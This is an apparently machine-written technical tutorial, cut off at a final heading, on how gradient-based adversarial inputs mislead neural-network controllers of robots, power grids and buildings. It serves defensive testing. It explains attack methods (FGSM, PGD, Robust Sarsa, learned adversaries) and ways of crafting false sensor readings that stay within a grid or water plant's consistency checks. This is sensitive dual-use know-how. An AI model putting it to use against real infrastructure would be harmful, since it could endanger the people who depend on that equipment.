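# Defending learned controllers of physical systems against gradient-based adversarial inputs

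## How a small input change can mislead a learned controller

A learned controller is a neural network that reads sensor values, such as a robot's joint angles, a power grid's voltages or a building's temperatures, and sets motors, switches or valves in response. Together with the equipment it controls, it forms what engineers call a cyber-physical system, in which computers run a physical process through sensors and actuators. With nearly every kind of neural network, someone who knows the network can compute a small change to its input that causes a large change in its output. Where a program that labels photographs would give a wrong label, a controller takes a wrong action, which then affects the sensor values it reads next. Defending a controller therefore requires understanding both how an attacker calculates the input change and how this feedback loop carries its effect forward.

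### The control loop

A feedback loop has four parts. The plant is the physical process, such as a heated room. Sensors measure it. The controller compares the measurements with a target, called the setpoint, and computes an action, which the actuators carry out. The plant responds and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. Two controller designs that predate neural networks matter here because defenders often pair them with a learned controller.

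The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes its action u from the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The proportional term of a PID controller responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past error and keeps adjusting the output until no error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which amounts to acting on a straight-line forecast, as FBSwiki's *PID Control* explains. PID controllers can suffer from windup, in which the integral keeps growing while an actuator sits at its limit, and the plant must overshoot before the sum runs down again. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, cites a 2002 survey of over 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and pulp and paper, in which 98% of the regulatory controllers used PID. PID has no special protection against a false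 sensor reading. The integral term removes the *measured* error, so a thermometer that reads one degree too high leaves the room one degree too cold for as long as the fault lasts.

At every sampling instant, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over the next N steps, given the current state and the limits on actions and states. It applies only the first action. *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2020) includes a small example. The next state is x + u, the cost is half the sum of the squared states and actions, the action must lie between −1 and 1, and N is 2. The resulting rule is u = −0.6x while x is within 5/3 of zero; beyond that range, the action stays at its limit. An error of ε in the reading of x can therefore change the action by at most 0.6ε. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl assume the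 state is known, which they concede is rare in practice. In a real plant, an estimator has to infer the state from sensor readings, so false readings reach MPC as well.

With a learned controller nobody writes down the rule. The designer picks a network with adjustable weights and lets it operate the plant, usually in simulation. Every step earns a numerical reward, for example for forward speed or for a temperature near the setpoint. As Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, training then adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected return

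J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The network that maps observations to actions is the policy. Many algorithms also train a second network, the value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s. This procedure is called reinforcement learning. It leaves behind a function with a usable derivative almost everywhere, since training by gradients requires one, and the function has learned only from the states that its own trial runs happened to visit. Attackers can exploit both facts.

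### Following the gradient

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how the score changes with each weight. With the weights held fixed, the same algorithm can compute how any chosen quantity L changes with each *input*. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇L(x). It has one number per sensor value, which is the rate at which L rises as that value rises. An attacker picks an L that the operator wants to keep small, such as the distance between the controller's action and the action it would have taken on unaltered readings. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute this gradient exactly, while a black-box attacker, without the weights, must work from a substitute network or from observed behaviour.

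If the attacker could report anything at all, the problem would be trivial. The usual restriction is a perturbation budget ε, which allows each input to move by at most ε from its true value. The permitted observations then form a box around the true reading s:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i }

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this box for simulated robots and measures it on normalised states. If normalising means dividing each reading by its standard deviation, a budget of ε = 0.075 allows an error of 0.15 °C on a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead applies ε to the raw coordinates before any normalisation, so its budgets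 cannot be compared across tasks. Readers therefore need to know the units to interpret a claim such as "robust to ε = 0.1".

Which corner of the box should the attacker choose? For a linear function, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the answer is exact: move every input by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The output then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this reasoning to neural networks by treating the network as linear near the current input, with the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single step:

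x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Computing the adversarial change takes one backward pass through the network. The network is vulnerable because small changes to many inputs add up. In a linear approximation with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by at most ε can move the output by as much as ε·m·n, so the potential damage grows with the number of inputs.

The linear picture is only an approximation, and it seems to be at its worst where the attack needs it. Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), found that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. They regard this as a refutation of the linear explanation. For a defender the practical lesson is narrower: a single straight step can miss a good deal,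 and it pays to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each. That is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

x(j+1) = Π[ x(j) + α · sign(∇L(x(j))) ]

Here α is a step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π is the projection back into the box, which resets any input that has moved by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. FGSM is the one-step case with α = ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They tested image classifiers that face one input at a time, so their results do not show how well PGD works against a controller, where an error now may matter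 less than the position it leaves the plant in ten steps later.

A gradient-based test can also make a controller look robust when it isn't. Suppose L is the squared distance between the action under attack and the action the controller takes on the unaltered reading. At the unaltered reading, L is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and FGSM leaves the reading unchanged. Zhang and colleagues note this vanishing gradient in their own version of the objective. Starting from a random point inside the box avoids it. A controller that picks from a short list of actions causes a similar problem, because its choice is constant almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

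Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, handled the jumps by replacing the hard choice with a smooth weighting over actions when computing the attack. They were the first to demonstrate such attacks on neural policies. They used FGSM to alter every frame seen by policies trained to play four Atari games with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases, even though a frame altered that slightly is identical to the original once stored at ordinary 8-bit precision. They also tried a budget that limits the total change rather than the change to each pixel. In Pong, the best attack under that budget drew a fake ball below the real one. The equivalent for a plant is one badly falsified sensor among many accurate ones, which the box does not describe.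 Kos and Song independently reported the same vulnerability at the same time in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017).

### Why random noise is a poor test

Engineers have long tested controllers with noisy sensors, but a small calculation shows that a controller that tolerates random errors of size ε can still fail when an attacker chooses errors of the same size.

Suppose a linear controller has 50 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and an attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.1. Each change can shift the action by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pushing all 50 inputs in the same direction by the full amount moves the action by 0.5. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel. If each input is off by 0.1 with an independent random sign, the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √50, or about 0.07, a seventh of the worst case. If the errors are instead independent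 and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.04.

More trials barely help. A random draw reaches the full 0.5 only if all 50 signs match the attack's, which has a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. In a million trials, the largest shift would typically be about 0.34, so the tester would underestimate the worst case by about a third.

The factor of seven in the example reflects a general result. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved that noise drawn uniformly from the box has to be larger than a worst-case change, by a factor of order Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²), before it flips a linear classifier's decision with some fixed small probability. With n equally weighted inputs, that ratio is √n, which is about 7 for 50 inputs and about 19 for the 376 inputs of Humanoid, a standard simulated walking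 robot. They extended the result to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the input. If one weight dominates all the others, the ratio falls to about 1, and random errors come about as close to the worst case as chosen ones. Noise testing is then fairly safe, so this particular effect is a minor concern for a thermostat with a single thermometer.

A learned controller can also lose far more reward to an attack than to random noise within the same budget. Zhang and colleagues tested a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its total reward averaged 3,168 without an attack. Random noise lowered the average to 2,915, a loss smaller than the ordinary spread between episodes, while the strongest attack lowered it to 734. Training with random noise doesn't make a network safe either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image classifier on inputs with random errors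 of ±ε, and it still misclassified 86% of FGSM images, compared with 89% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

### What feedback adds

So far the controller has acted once. In a loop it acts again on the consequences, and this can shrink the damage or multiply it. The simplest plant that shows both outcomes is an integrator, whose state moves in proportion to the action:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 · u(t), with u(t) = −k · (x(t) + δ(t)) and |δ(t)| ≤ ε

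The target is x = 0, k is the controller's gain, and δ is the false part of the reading. Writing a for 0.1k and substituting gives

x(t+1) = (1 − a) · x(t) − a · δ(t)

If a lies between 0 and 1, the size of the new deviation is at most a weighted average of the old one and ε. Repeating the step t times gives the bound

|x(t)| ≤ (1 − a)ᵗ · |x(0)| + (1 − (1 − a)ᵗ) · ε

The initial deviation dies away, and in the long run the plant stays within ε of its target whatever sequence of false readings the attacker chooses. With k = 2, ε = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, the bound on the distance from the target is 0.20 after ten steps and 0.11 after twenty. The attacker does best by reporting the same false offset at every step, which leaves the plant ε away from its target. Offsets with random signs do less harm because the loop averages them out. At this gain they leave a standard deviation of only ε/3,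 so testing with random noise understates the risk even with one sensor.

These results depend on the gain k. At k = 15, a is 1.5 and the controller overcorrects at every step, so an attacker who alternates the sign of δ can hold the plant at 3ε. At k = 19, the attacker can hold it at 19ε. Above k = 20, the loop is unstable even without an attacker.

For a neural network, the counterpart of k is the local slope of its output with respect to its input. Unlike the gain of a PID controller, this slope isn't chosen by an engineer, and it can be gentle in one region and very steep in the next. In the integrator loop, the gap between two nearly identical runs grows by half at each step while both stay in a region where the slope is 25.

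Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of growth in trained policies using the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ. A tiny gap between two runs changes roughly as e to the power λt, so the runs converge when λ is negative. For the integrator with k = 2, λ is ln 0.8, or about −0.22 per step. Young and Pugeault trained policies on seven simulated tasks and shifted the starting state by 0.0001. On the three simplest tasks (a point mass and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart), policies trained with the algorithms SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, like the well-tuned integrator, while those trained with a third algorithm, Dreamer V3, had small positive ones. On the four walking and running tasks, every policy had a positive exponent. With no controller acting, λ was zero on all the tasks, so the divergence came from the learned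 policies and not from the simulated bodies alone. In one walking task, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs visibly diverge after 50 steps and led to quite different total rewards.

These runs had no attacker, and Young and Pugeault disturbed the true state once, whereas an attacker would disturb the readings repeatedly. The runs are still relevant because a false reading changes the action, which then changes the next true state. The disturbed and undisturbed runs separate but remain in the same general region, and some of these policies still score well. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the loop will correct a small error.

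A deviation can also move the plant into states that the network's training didn't cover. A walking robot trained only on nearly upright postures has learned no response to a lean of 40 degrees, so its output there is arbitrary. An attacker may be able to make the robot fall just by giving it several small pushes towards the limits of its training, after which even accurate sensor readings no longer help much. Classical controllers have limits too. Rawlings and colleagues warn that uncertainty may take the state outside the region in which the MPC problem has a solution, but an engineer can often compute that region in advance.

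The integrator bound holds for *every* sequence of readings within ε, including those an attacker chooses. Such a guarantee fails when the attacker exceeds ε or the model of the plant is wrong, so a defender should check those two assumptions before giving up on classical control theory. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) concludes too quickly from attacks of this type that the theory's guarantees are fragile. It argues that the theory assumes bounded disturbances, while adversarial changes use the system's own dynamics to amplify small errors.

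Because the harm unfolds over time, a tester can also compute the gradient over time. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) treated the plant and network as one system with a written safety requirement. Their method runs a simulation, finds the moment when the system comes closest to breaking the requirement, and works backwards from that moment to calculate which changes to the starting state and external inputs would bring the system closer to a violation. Combined with random restarts, the search found violations in their case study where black-box methods found none. The method needs linear approximations of the system along each run, which common engineering software supplies. It varies the commands and starting conditions, whereas an attacker targeting the sensors would vary their readings.

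### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models the plant as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a discount factor, and probabilities p that give the next state from the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an attacker that can change what the controller observes but cannot directly change the plant. At each step, the attacker replaces the controller's observation of the true state s with a false observation ν(s) from the permitted set B(s). The policy chooses an action based on ν(s), but the plant's next state depends on that action and the true state s. The controller's total reward in this process is called its attack reward.

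*MDRC* (2026) gives the example of a traffic signal controller. Corrupted sensors, disrupted communications or a partial sensor failure alter the observation the controller receives without changing the actual traffic at the junction.

Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy in this model, a standard iterative calculation converges to the policy's value under the strongest possible attacker. Choosing the best policy is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in this model a policy that randomizes its actions can beat every deterministic one. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns no reward with one. There may be no single policy that is best in every state, so a defender may have to decide which states matter most.

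The loss of value is provably at most a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities. This bound is a reason to keep that change small, but it is too loose to use as a safety margin. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single-step reward, but no attack could reduce the value by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 0.01.

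Other research on "robust" controllers often changes something other than the controller's input. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the adversary alters the aircraft's aerodynamics, while the controller still receives accurate information about the aircraft's state. An adversary can also alter the controller's action before it reaches the actuators. *Keep on Going* (2025), which studies humanoid robots, allows changes to observations and actions together, with a separate limit for each. Training on changed aerodynamics does not expose a controller to false airspeed readings, so good results in one setting are not evidence of robustness in the other.

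Defences against altered observations fall into three families. The first changes the network, either by training it on attacked inputs or by limiting how much its action can change when its input changes. The second leaves the network unchanged and compares each reading with the prediction of a plant model, so that false readings can be rejected or repaired. The third adds a classical controller, such as PID or MPC, which either shares control with the network or takes over when a monitor flags the network as unsafe.

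## Setting the attack limits and testing the undefended controller

Judging a defence requires first stating which attack it must withstand. The threat model does this by specifying which inputs an attacker could alter, by how much and for how long, and what the attacker knows about the controller. The defender then attacks a copy of the undefended controller in simulation, within these limits, and records the losses as a baseline for every later defence to improve on.

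### What an attacker could alter

The list starts with everything the controller reads, including the inputs of any monitor. The defender traces the path each input takes. A sensor may sit on the same circuit board as the controller or report over a network, a weather forecast may come from an outside supplier, and the time of day may come from the controller's own clock. In *The ART of CityLearn*, a master's thesis on a learned controller for a building's battery, Broda-Milian (2024) points out that grid operators often cannot guard their own sensors, which sit in customers' buildings or at isolated points of the grid, so even a physically secure controller may depend on readings sent over an exposed link. Broda-Milian assumes an attacker who can rewrite every observation on its way to the controller and can read the controller's weights but not change them.

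That is a generous assumption for a large plant. *ConAML* (constrained adversarial machine learning; Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) argues that an attacker will more often control only some of the sensors and not know what the others read. Such an attacker can still draw plausible values for the unseen sensors from historical data and look for one change that works with most of them. *ConAML* also requires that the altered readings obey the physics of the plant and that the attacker finish the calculation within one sampling period. The time limit does little to protect slow plants. On a simulated power grid, the paper's black-box searches took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds on average, while traditional grid control systems sample every two to four seconds. A robot that samples a hundred times a second leaves only 10 milliseconds, but an attacker who has trained a network in advance to generate the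 changes needs only one pass through it at each step.

Controllers that read camera images need separate entries in the threat model. These include vision-language-action policies, which are large networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. An attacker who controls the video link can alter every pixel, but one who can only place an object in view has to work with changing light and viewing angles. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear output weighted them all equally, an attacker's chosen changes could move it about 390 times as far as random changes of the same size typically would. Some other controllers use a world model, a learned simulator of their surroundings that also summarises past readings. A false reading can stay in that summary after the attack stops, so the test should keep running for a while after the last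 altered input.

### Readings that must agree with one another

The box of permitted observations lets every input move independently. Real readings often cannot. In an example from Li and colleagues, one meter measures the current entering a junction and two others measure the currents leaving it, so the first must equal the sum of the other two. Many plants discard readings that break such a rule. If M is the list of true readings and the rules take the form ΦM = φ, the altered readings M + Δ must satisfy the same equation. Subtracting one from the other leaves

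ΦΔ = 0

For the junction, this means δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃.

Suppose the attacker may change each meter by up to 0.5 amperes, and the controller's output responds to all three with a weight of 1. An attacker who ignores the rule can add 0.5 to every meter and move the output by 1.5. The plant's check would catch this, because the reported incoming current rises by 0.5 while the outgoing currents rise by a total of 1.0. The best consistent attack adds 0.5 to the first meter and 0.25 to each of the others, which moves the output by 1.0. If the weights are instead 1, −1 and −1, the unrestricted attack can still move the output by 1.5, but a consistent attack cannot move it, since δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃ is always zero. A test that used only the per-meter limits would fail this network, even though no attacker could influence it through these meters without setting off the check.

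For water pipes, the constraints are inequalities. The flow into a branching pipe must be at least the sum of the flows recorded by two downstream meters. The search algorithm of Li and colleagues follows the gradient while all the inequalities hold. When a step would violate one, the algorithm moves parallel to the boundary of that constraint instead.

These rules make an attack harder but may not prevent it. Li and colleagues tested neural networks that detect false data, rather than controllers, on a simulated power grid with 46 current readings and on data recorded at a small working water-treatment plant. The grid detector was 98.3% accurate overall. Attackers who didn't know its weights, saw only the sensors they controlled and obeyed the physical rules reduced the share of false readings it caught to 14.4% when they controlled 10 sensors, 4.3% with 13 and 28.1% with 15.

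Adding sensors to an attacker's existing set cannot weaken the best possible attack, because an attacker with 15 sensors can leave five of them alone. Li and colleagues conclude that compromising more sensors does not guarantee a better attack, because more sensors bring more rules, but this should give defenders little comfort. The uneven figures more likely reflect the search method and the different test data in each case. The amount of false data also rose each time, to nearly five times its original size with 15 sensors.

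A physical rule limits the attacker only if the plant checks it during operation. If nothing compares the three meters, the attacker can choose any combination of readings within the box, and the test should allow every such combination.

### Turning ε into engineering units

When the attack limit ε applies to sensor readings divided by their standard deviations, the same ε gives each sensor a different limit in its own units. The table shows these limits for a building's sensors at ε = 0.075, using illustrative standard deviations.

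| Reading | Standard deviation | Largest false change |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 1.5 °C | 0.11 °C |
| Outdoor temperature | 8 °C | 0.6 °C |
| Carbon dioxide | 200 ppm | 15 ppm |
| Battery charge | 30 percentage points | 2.25 percentage points |
| Net power draw | 1.2 kW | 90 W |

The single ε is wrong for almost all of these sensors. A cheap room thermometer can be off by 0.5 °C without any attacker, so a budget of 0.11 °C doesn't cover ordinary error. An attacker who controls the link from the power meter has no reason to stop at 90 watts and could report any value that the building's checks accept. A test that applies ε to every input also alters the controller's clock, which the attacker may be unable to reach.

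Giving each sensor its own limit εᵢ makes more sense. For an input that the attacker cannot reach, the limit should be its ordinary measurement error, which is practically zero for a clock. For an exposed sensor, it should be the largest change that the plant's checks would let through, or the sensor's full range if there are no checks. Gradient attacks work the same way with separate limits. Broda-Milian did something similar when looking for an inconspicuous attack. It left the time and solar-generation inputs unchanged and used a limit of 0.03 for the rest, except for net electricity consumption, which had a smaller limit.

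That 0.03 is a fraction of each input's range from minimum to maximum, not of its standard deviation. If the outdoor temperature ranges over 40 °C, a limit of 0.03 allows an error of 1.2 °C, twice the error that 0.075 allows in the table.

Standard deviations also depend on the data used to compute them. For one group of controllers, Zhang and colleagues in 2020 computed them from undisturbed runs of the ordinary controller. If a defender instead recomputed them for each controller, a steadier controller would get smaller standard deviations and therefore a smaller physical budget at the same ε, which would make it look more robust than it is. To compare two controllers fairly, the defender should fix the budget in physical units, such as degrees or amperes, and convert it for each network. Scaling by standard deviation also gives almost no budget to sensors whose readings barely change in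 normal operation, such as a pressure gauge on a well-regulated tank, even though a false pressure reading could be among the most dangerous.

The budgets in the 2020 experiments ranged from 0.05 for a simulated walking robot to 1.5 for a simulated reaching arm. A budget of 1.5 allows every reading to be wrong by up to one and a half standard deviations. Researchers can use such values to compare training methods on the same task, but the values are a poor guide to what a real plant should withstand, because simulated robots have no physical sensors whose errors could justify a particular number.

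If the plant checks for sudden jumps, the threat model should also limit how quickly the error added to a reading may change. Broda-Milian compared the budget with each input's usual hourly change, and noted that a much larger budget may show up as extra variation. An attacker allowed 0.6 °C in either direction can make a reading jump by 1.2 °C in one step, or hold it 0.6 °C too high for a week. A test should include both patterns and repeat them at several budgets to find where the controller starts to fail.

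### Three attacks that choose one reading at a time

Once the limits are written down, the defender needs a way to search for attacks within them. The attacks below come mostly from two papers on controllers trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

The critic-based attack uses the value function Q, also called the critic, to look for the false reading ŝ in B(s) that minimises

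Q(s, π(ŝ))

where π(ŝ) is the action the controller takes on the false reading. The true state s stays in the first position because the plant is still in that state. By the chain rule, the gradient combines how the estimated return changes with the action and how the action changes with the reading. The attacker needs the weights of both the policy and the critic. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of this attack put the false state in both positions when computing the gradient, and that correcting this made it more successful.

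The attack's strength depends on the critic's accuracy. The controller uses the critic only during training, so the critic may be badly wrong about actions the controller seldom takes. If it rates a harmless action as disastrous, the attack steers the controller towards that action and the reward hardly falls, which makes the controller look more robust than it is.

PPO makes this worse because it trains no Q, only a function V(s) that rates states. A tester can look for the reading with the lowest V(ŝ), but a reading that describes a bad state doesn't necessarily cause a bad action. If a robot standing upright receives the readings of a robot about to fall, it may just take a corrective step. In the 2020 tests, this attack lowered the average reward of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, from 4,619 to 4,589, while a different attack with the same budget lowered it to 914.

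The maximal action difference attack does without a critic. It looks for the reading that changes the controller's action the most. PPO controllers usually draw their action from a bell curve with mean π(s) and covariance Σ, and the attack maximises

(π(s) − π(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s) − π(ŝ))

If the motors vary independently, this is the sum of each motor's squared shift divided by its variance. A shift of 0.2 adds 4 for a motor with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.16 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attack is easy to run because it needs only the policy's weights, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In 2020 it cut Humanoid's reward from 5,271 to 1,140 but left Walker2d's at 4,469.

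The Robust Sarsa attack, which did bring Walker2d down to 914, trains a new critic for the finished controller. The tester freezes the policy, runs it, and records each state, action and reward together with the next state s′ and next action a′. The new critic then learns to make the quantity

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

small on average, where the maximum covers all actions â close to a. The first term asks that the value of an action match the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second penalises a critic whose estimate swings sharply when the action changes slightly, and λ sets how much this counts. Without the penalty, the attack tends to follow steep slopes in the critic that correspond to nothing in the plant. With the new critic, the tester runs the critic-based attack as before, so the attack needs the policy's weights and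 recordings of its runs, but not the critic from training.

The penalty made a large difference on Hopper, the one-legged robot. An attack using an ordinary newly trained critic cut its reward from 3,168 to 2,757, while the Robust Sarsa attack cut it to 779. On Humanoid the ordinary critic did more damage, reducing the reward to 716, compared with 1,036 for Robust Sarsa. A tester should therefore train critics with several values of λ, including zero, and keep the lowest reward.

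### Why the strongest attack has to be learned

All three attacks choose each false reading separately. Even Robust Sarsa learns its critic from undisturbed runs, so its values are estimates for a controller that receives true readings from the next step onwards. An attacker who plans to send more false readings might do more damage overall by causing little harm now and moving the plant to a state where the next false reading will cause more. For example, the attacker could shift a walking robot's weight forward over several steps before making it fall.

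Choosing a sequence of moves for the best long-run total is exactly what reinforcement learning does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, set the problem up in this way. The adversary's state is the true state of the plant, its action is the false reading, and its reward at each step is −r, the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The chance that the plant moves from s to s′ after the adversary shows ŝ is

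p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

with the sum running over all actions a. Because the controller's weights are frozen, this chance depends only on the current state and the false reading. From the adversary's side, the controller is just another part of the plant, and the whole is an ordinary Markov decision process, whose optimal policy is the worst possible adversary. In a small enough plant a computer can find it exactly.

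Zhang and colleagues tested an agent in a grid world, where it had to walk to a target and avoid traps. The agent used a table of the best move for every square instead of a neural network. An adversary that could report a neighbouring square in place of the true one still made the agent run into a trap repeatedly. Part of the weakness therefore lies in the policy itself, which was optimal only when its observations were correct, and smoothing a neural network would not remove that part.

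For larger plants, the adversary is a second neural network. At every step it takes the true state as input and outputs a change to the controller's reading, which the test program clips to the permitted box. The controller acts on the altered reading, the plant advances one step, and the adversary receives a reward of −r. After each batch of steps, the learning algorithm updates the adversary's weights. This method does not need the controller's gradients, but it does require running the controller many thousands of times, which is easy for a defender with a simulator and much harder for an outsider.

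The search is not guaranteed to succeed. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each controller and reported the most damaging. Against one Walker2d controller with a memory of past readings, the best of these adversaries reduced the reward to 1,523, while the Robust Sarsa attack reduced it to 1,259. The sensible course is to run every attack and record the lowest reward as the attack reward. The worst case is at least that bad, and a stronger search might find something worse.

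### What undefended controllers lost

The 2021 paper applied these attacks to ordinary PPO controllers for four simulated robots, whose reward depends largely on moving forward. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. The imitator row shows a black-box attack. The tester trains a copy of the controller on 100 episodes of its readings and actions, then computes the maximal action difference attack on the copy.

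| | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Critic-based | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| Imitator | 2,234 | 2,786 | 3,668 | 1,637 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
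| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

Testing a controller with random noise can hide how vulnerable it is to attack. Random errors reduced the reward of Ant, a four-legged robot, by about 7%, which is less than its normal variation between episodes, while the learned adversary drove the reward below zero. Earlier attacks had mostly made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, but the learned adversary made them travel in the wrong direction. Hopper's reward under attack varied by only about 9 points between episodes, so the attack worked almost equally well every time.

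Random noise reduced the reward on Hopper and Walker2d by about a third. The 2020 paper reports a reward of 2,915 under random noise for a Hopper controller with the same unattacked average, compared with 2,101 here. Each test used 50 episodes, so a gap of about 800 is unlikely to be due to chance, and either the noise or the controller probably differed. Anyone who uses noise as a baseline should state exactly how they generated it.

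Keeping the weights secret did not reliably protect the controller. An attack computed on an imitator did slightly more damage than one computed on the real network on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but much less on Ant. Adding memory without defensive training did not help much either. On HalfCheetah, the score of a PPO controller with memory fell from 5,609 to −886 under attack.

These figures are several years old and come from small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Each column describes one controller, the one with median robustness among 21 training runs. All the experiments ran in a physics simulator, where the adversary saw the exact state and could alter every input separately. The inputs include joint angles and joint speeds, which have to agree on a real robot because speed is the rate at which the angle changes. A plant that checked for this agreement would rule out some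 of the attacks in the table. The results show that a controller can perform well on average and still fail almost completely under small chosen errors, but we can't use them to predict how much performance a particular machine would lose.

### A battery controller in a simulated building

Broda-Milian's experiments are closer to an application. They use CityLearn, a simulator that replays recorded weather and electricity demand from buildings. Once an hour, the controller decides how much to charge or discharge one building's battery, based on 31 inputs about the time, the weather and the building. The main controller used PPO and chose from 20 actions. Without an attack, it reduced electricity consumption by over 10% compared with a building with no battery.

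An untargeted attack, which accepts any action other than the controller's own choice, succeeded at about 99% of time steps with changes of at most 7% of each input's range, and in most cases a smaller change was enough. Yet the building's performance worsened by only about 5%. The altered actions were typically two or three places away from the original on the list of 20, and only 6% of them turned charging into discharging or the reverse. A method that searches for the smallest successful change altered every action, again with little effect on consumption. The share of changed actions, which studies of image classifiers would report as the success rate, is therefore a poor measure of damage to a plant.

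To make the attack aim for the worst action instead, Broda-Milian trained a second controller to maximise consumption and used its choices as targets. Consumption more than tripled, but the false readings were obviously distorted. Broda-Milian also devised a compromise that aims for a group of actions instead of one exact action. It more than doubled the effect of the untargeted attack while changing the readings by a similar amount.

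Attacking only in the roughly half of hours that the critic rated most valuable did no more harm than attacking in a random half. Broda-Milian attributes this to the simulator's lack of critical moments, since the grid can supply unlimited power and a bad decision never causes an outage. The result would probably not hold for a system with a few decisive moments, such as an aircraft during landing.

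With the same training algorithm, choosing from a fixed list of actions reduced the effect of an attack by about three quarters compared with choosing any value in a continuous range. After Broda-Milian shrank the changes to the inputs until they looked like normal data, the effect on the controller with the fixed list became insignificant, while one with continuous actions still lost performance. However, controllers with fewer than ten actions performed noticeably worse without an attack.

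Broda-Milian also trained a controller in alternation with a learned adversary. This controller lost less reward than the ordinary one under every attack tested, but it earned less without an attack, so it still consumed more electricity in total under the untargeted attacks. When the adversary had a larger budget during training, the controller learned never to use the battery. No attack could make that policy worse, but it was useless. A defender who reports only the drop in reward would rate it as perfectly robust, so defenders always need to report the natural reward beside the reward under attack.

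In the black-box test, attacks crafted using an imitator trained on logged readings and actions changed about twice as many of the controller's actions as random noise of the same size. The noise had to be roughly ten times larger to change as many. Such logs may be easier to obtain than the network's weights, so a defender should include them in the threat model.

None of these attacks ran against a physical building, and the four robots in the PPO tests were simulated too. Li and colleagues altered data that had already been recorded at a real water plant. Broda-Milian cites many real cyberattacks on energy systems and other infrastructure, but describes adversarial examples as a further route for attackers only "in concept". The argument for defending against adversarial examples therefore relies on experiments and the general record of intrusions, not on a documented incident involving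 a learned controller.

### Counting safety violations separately

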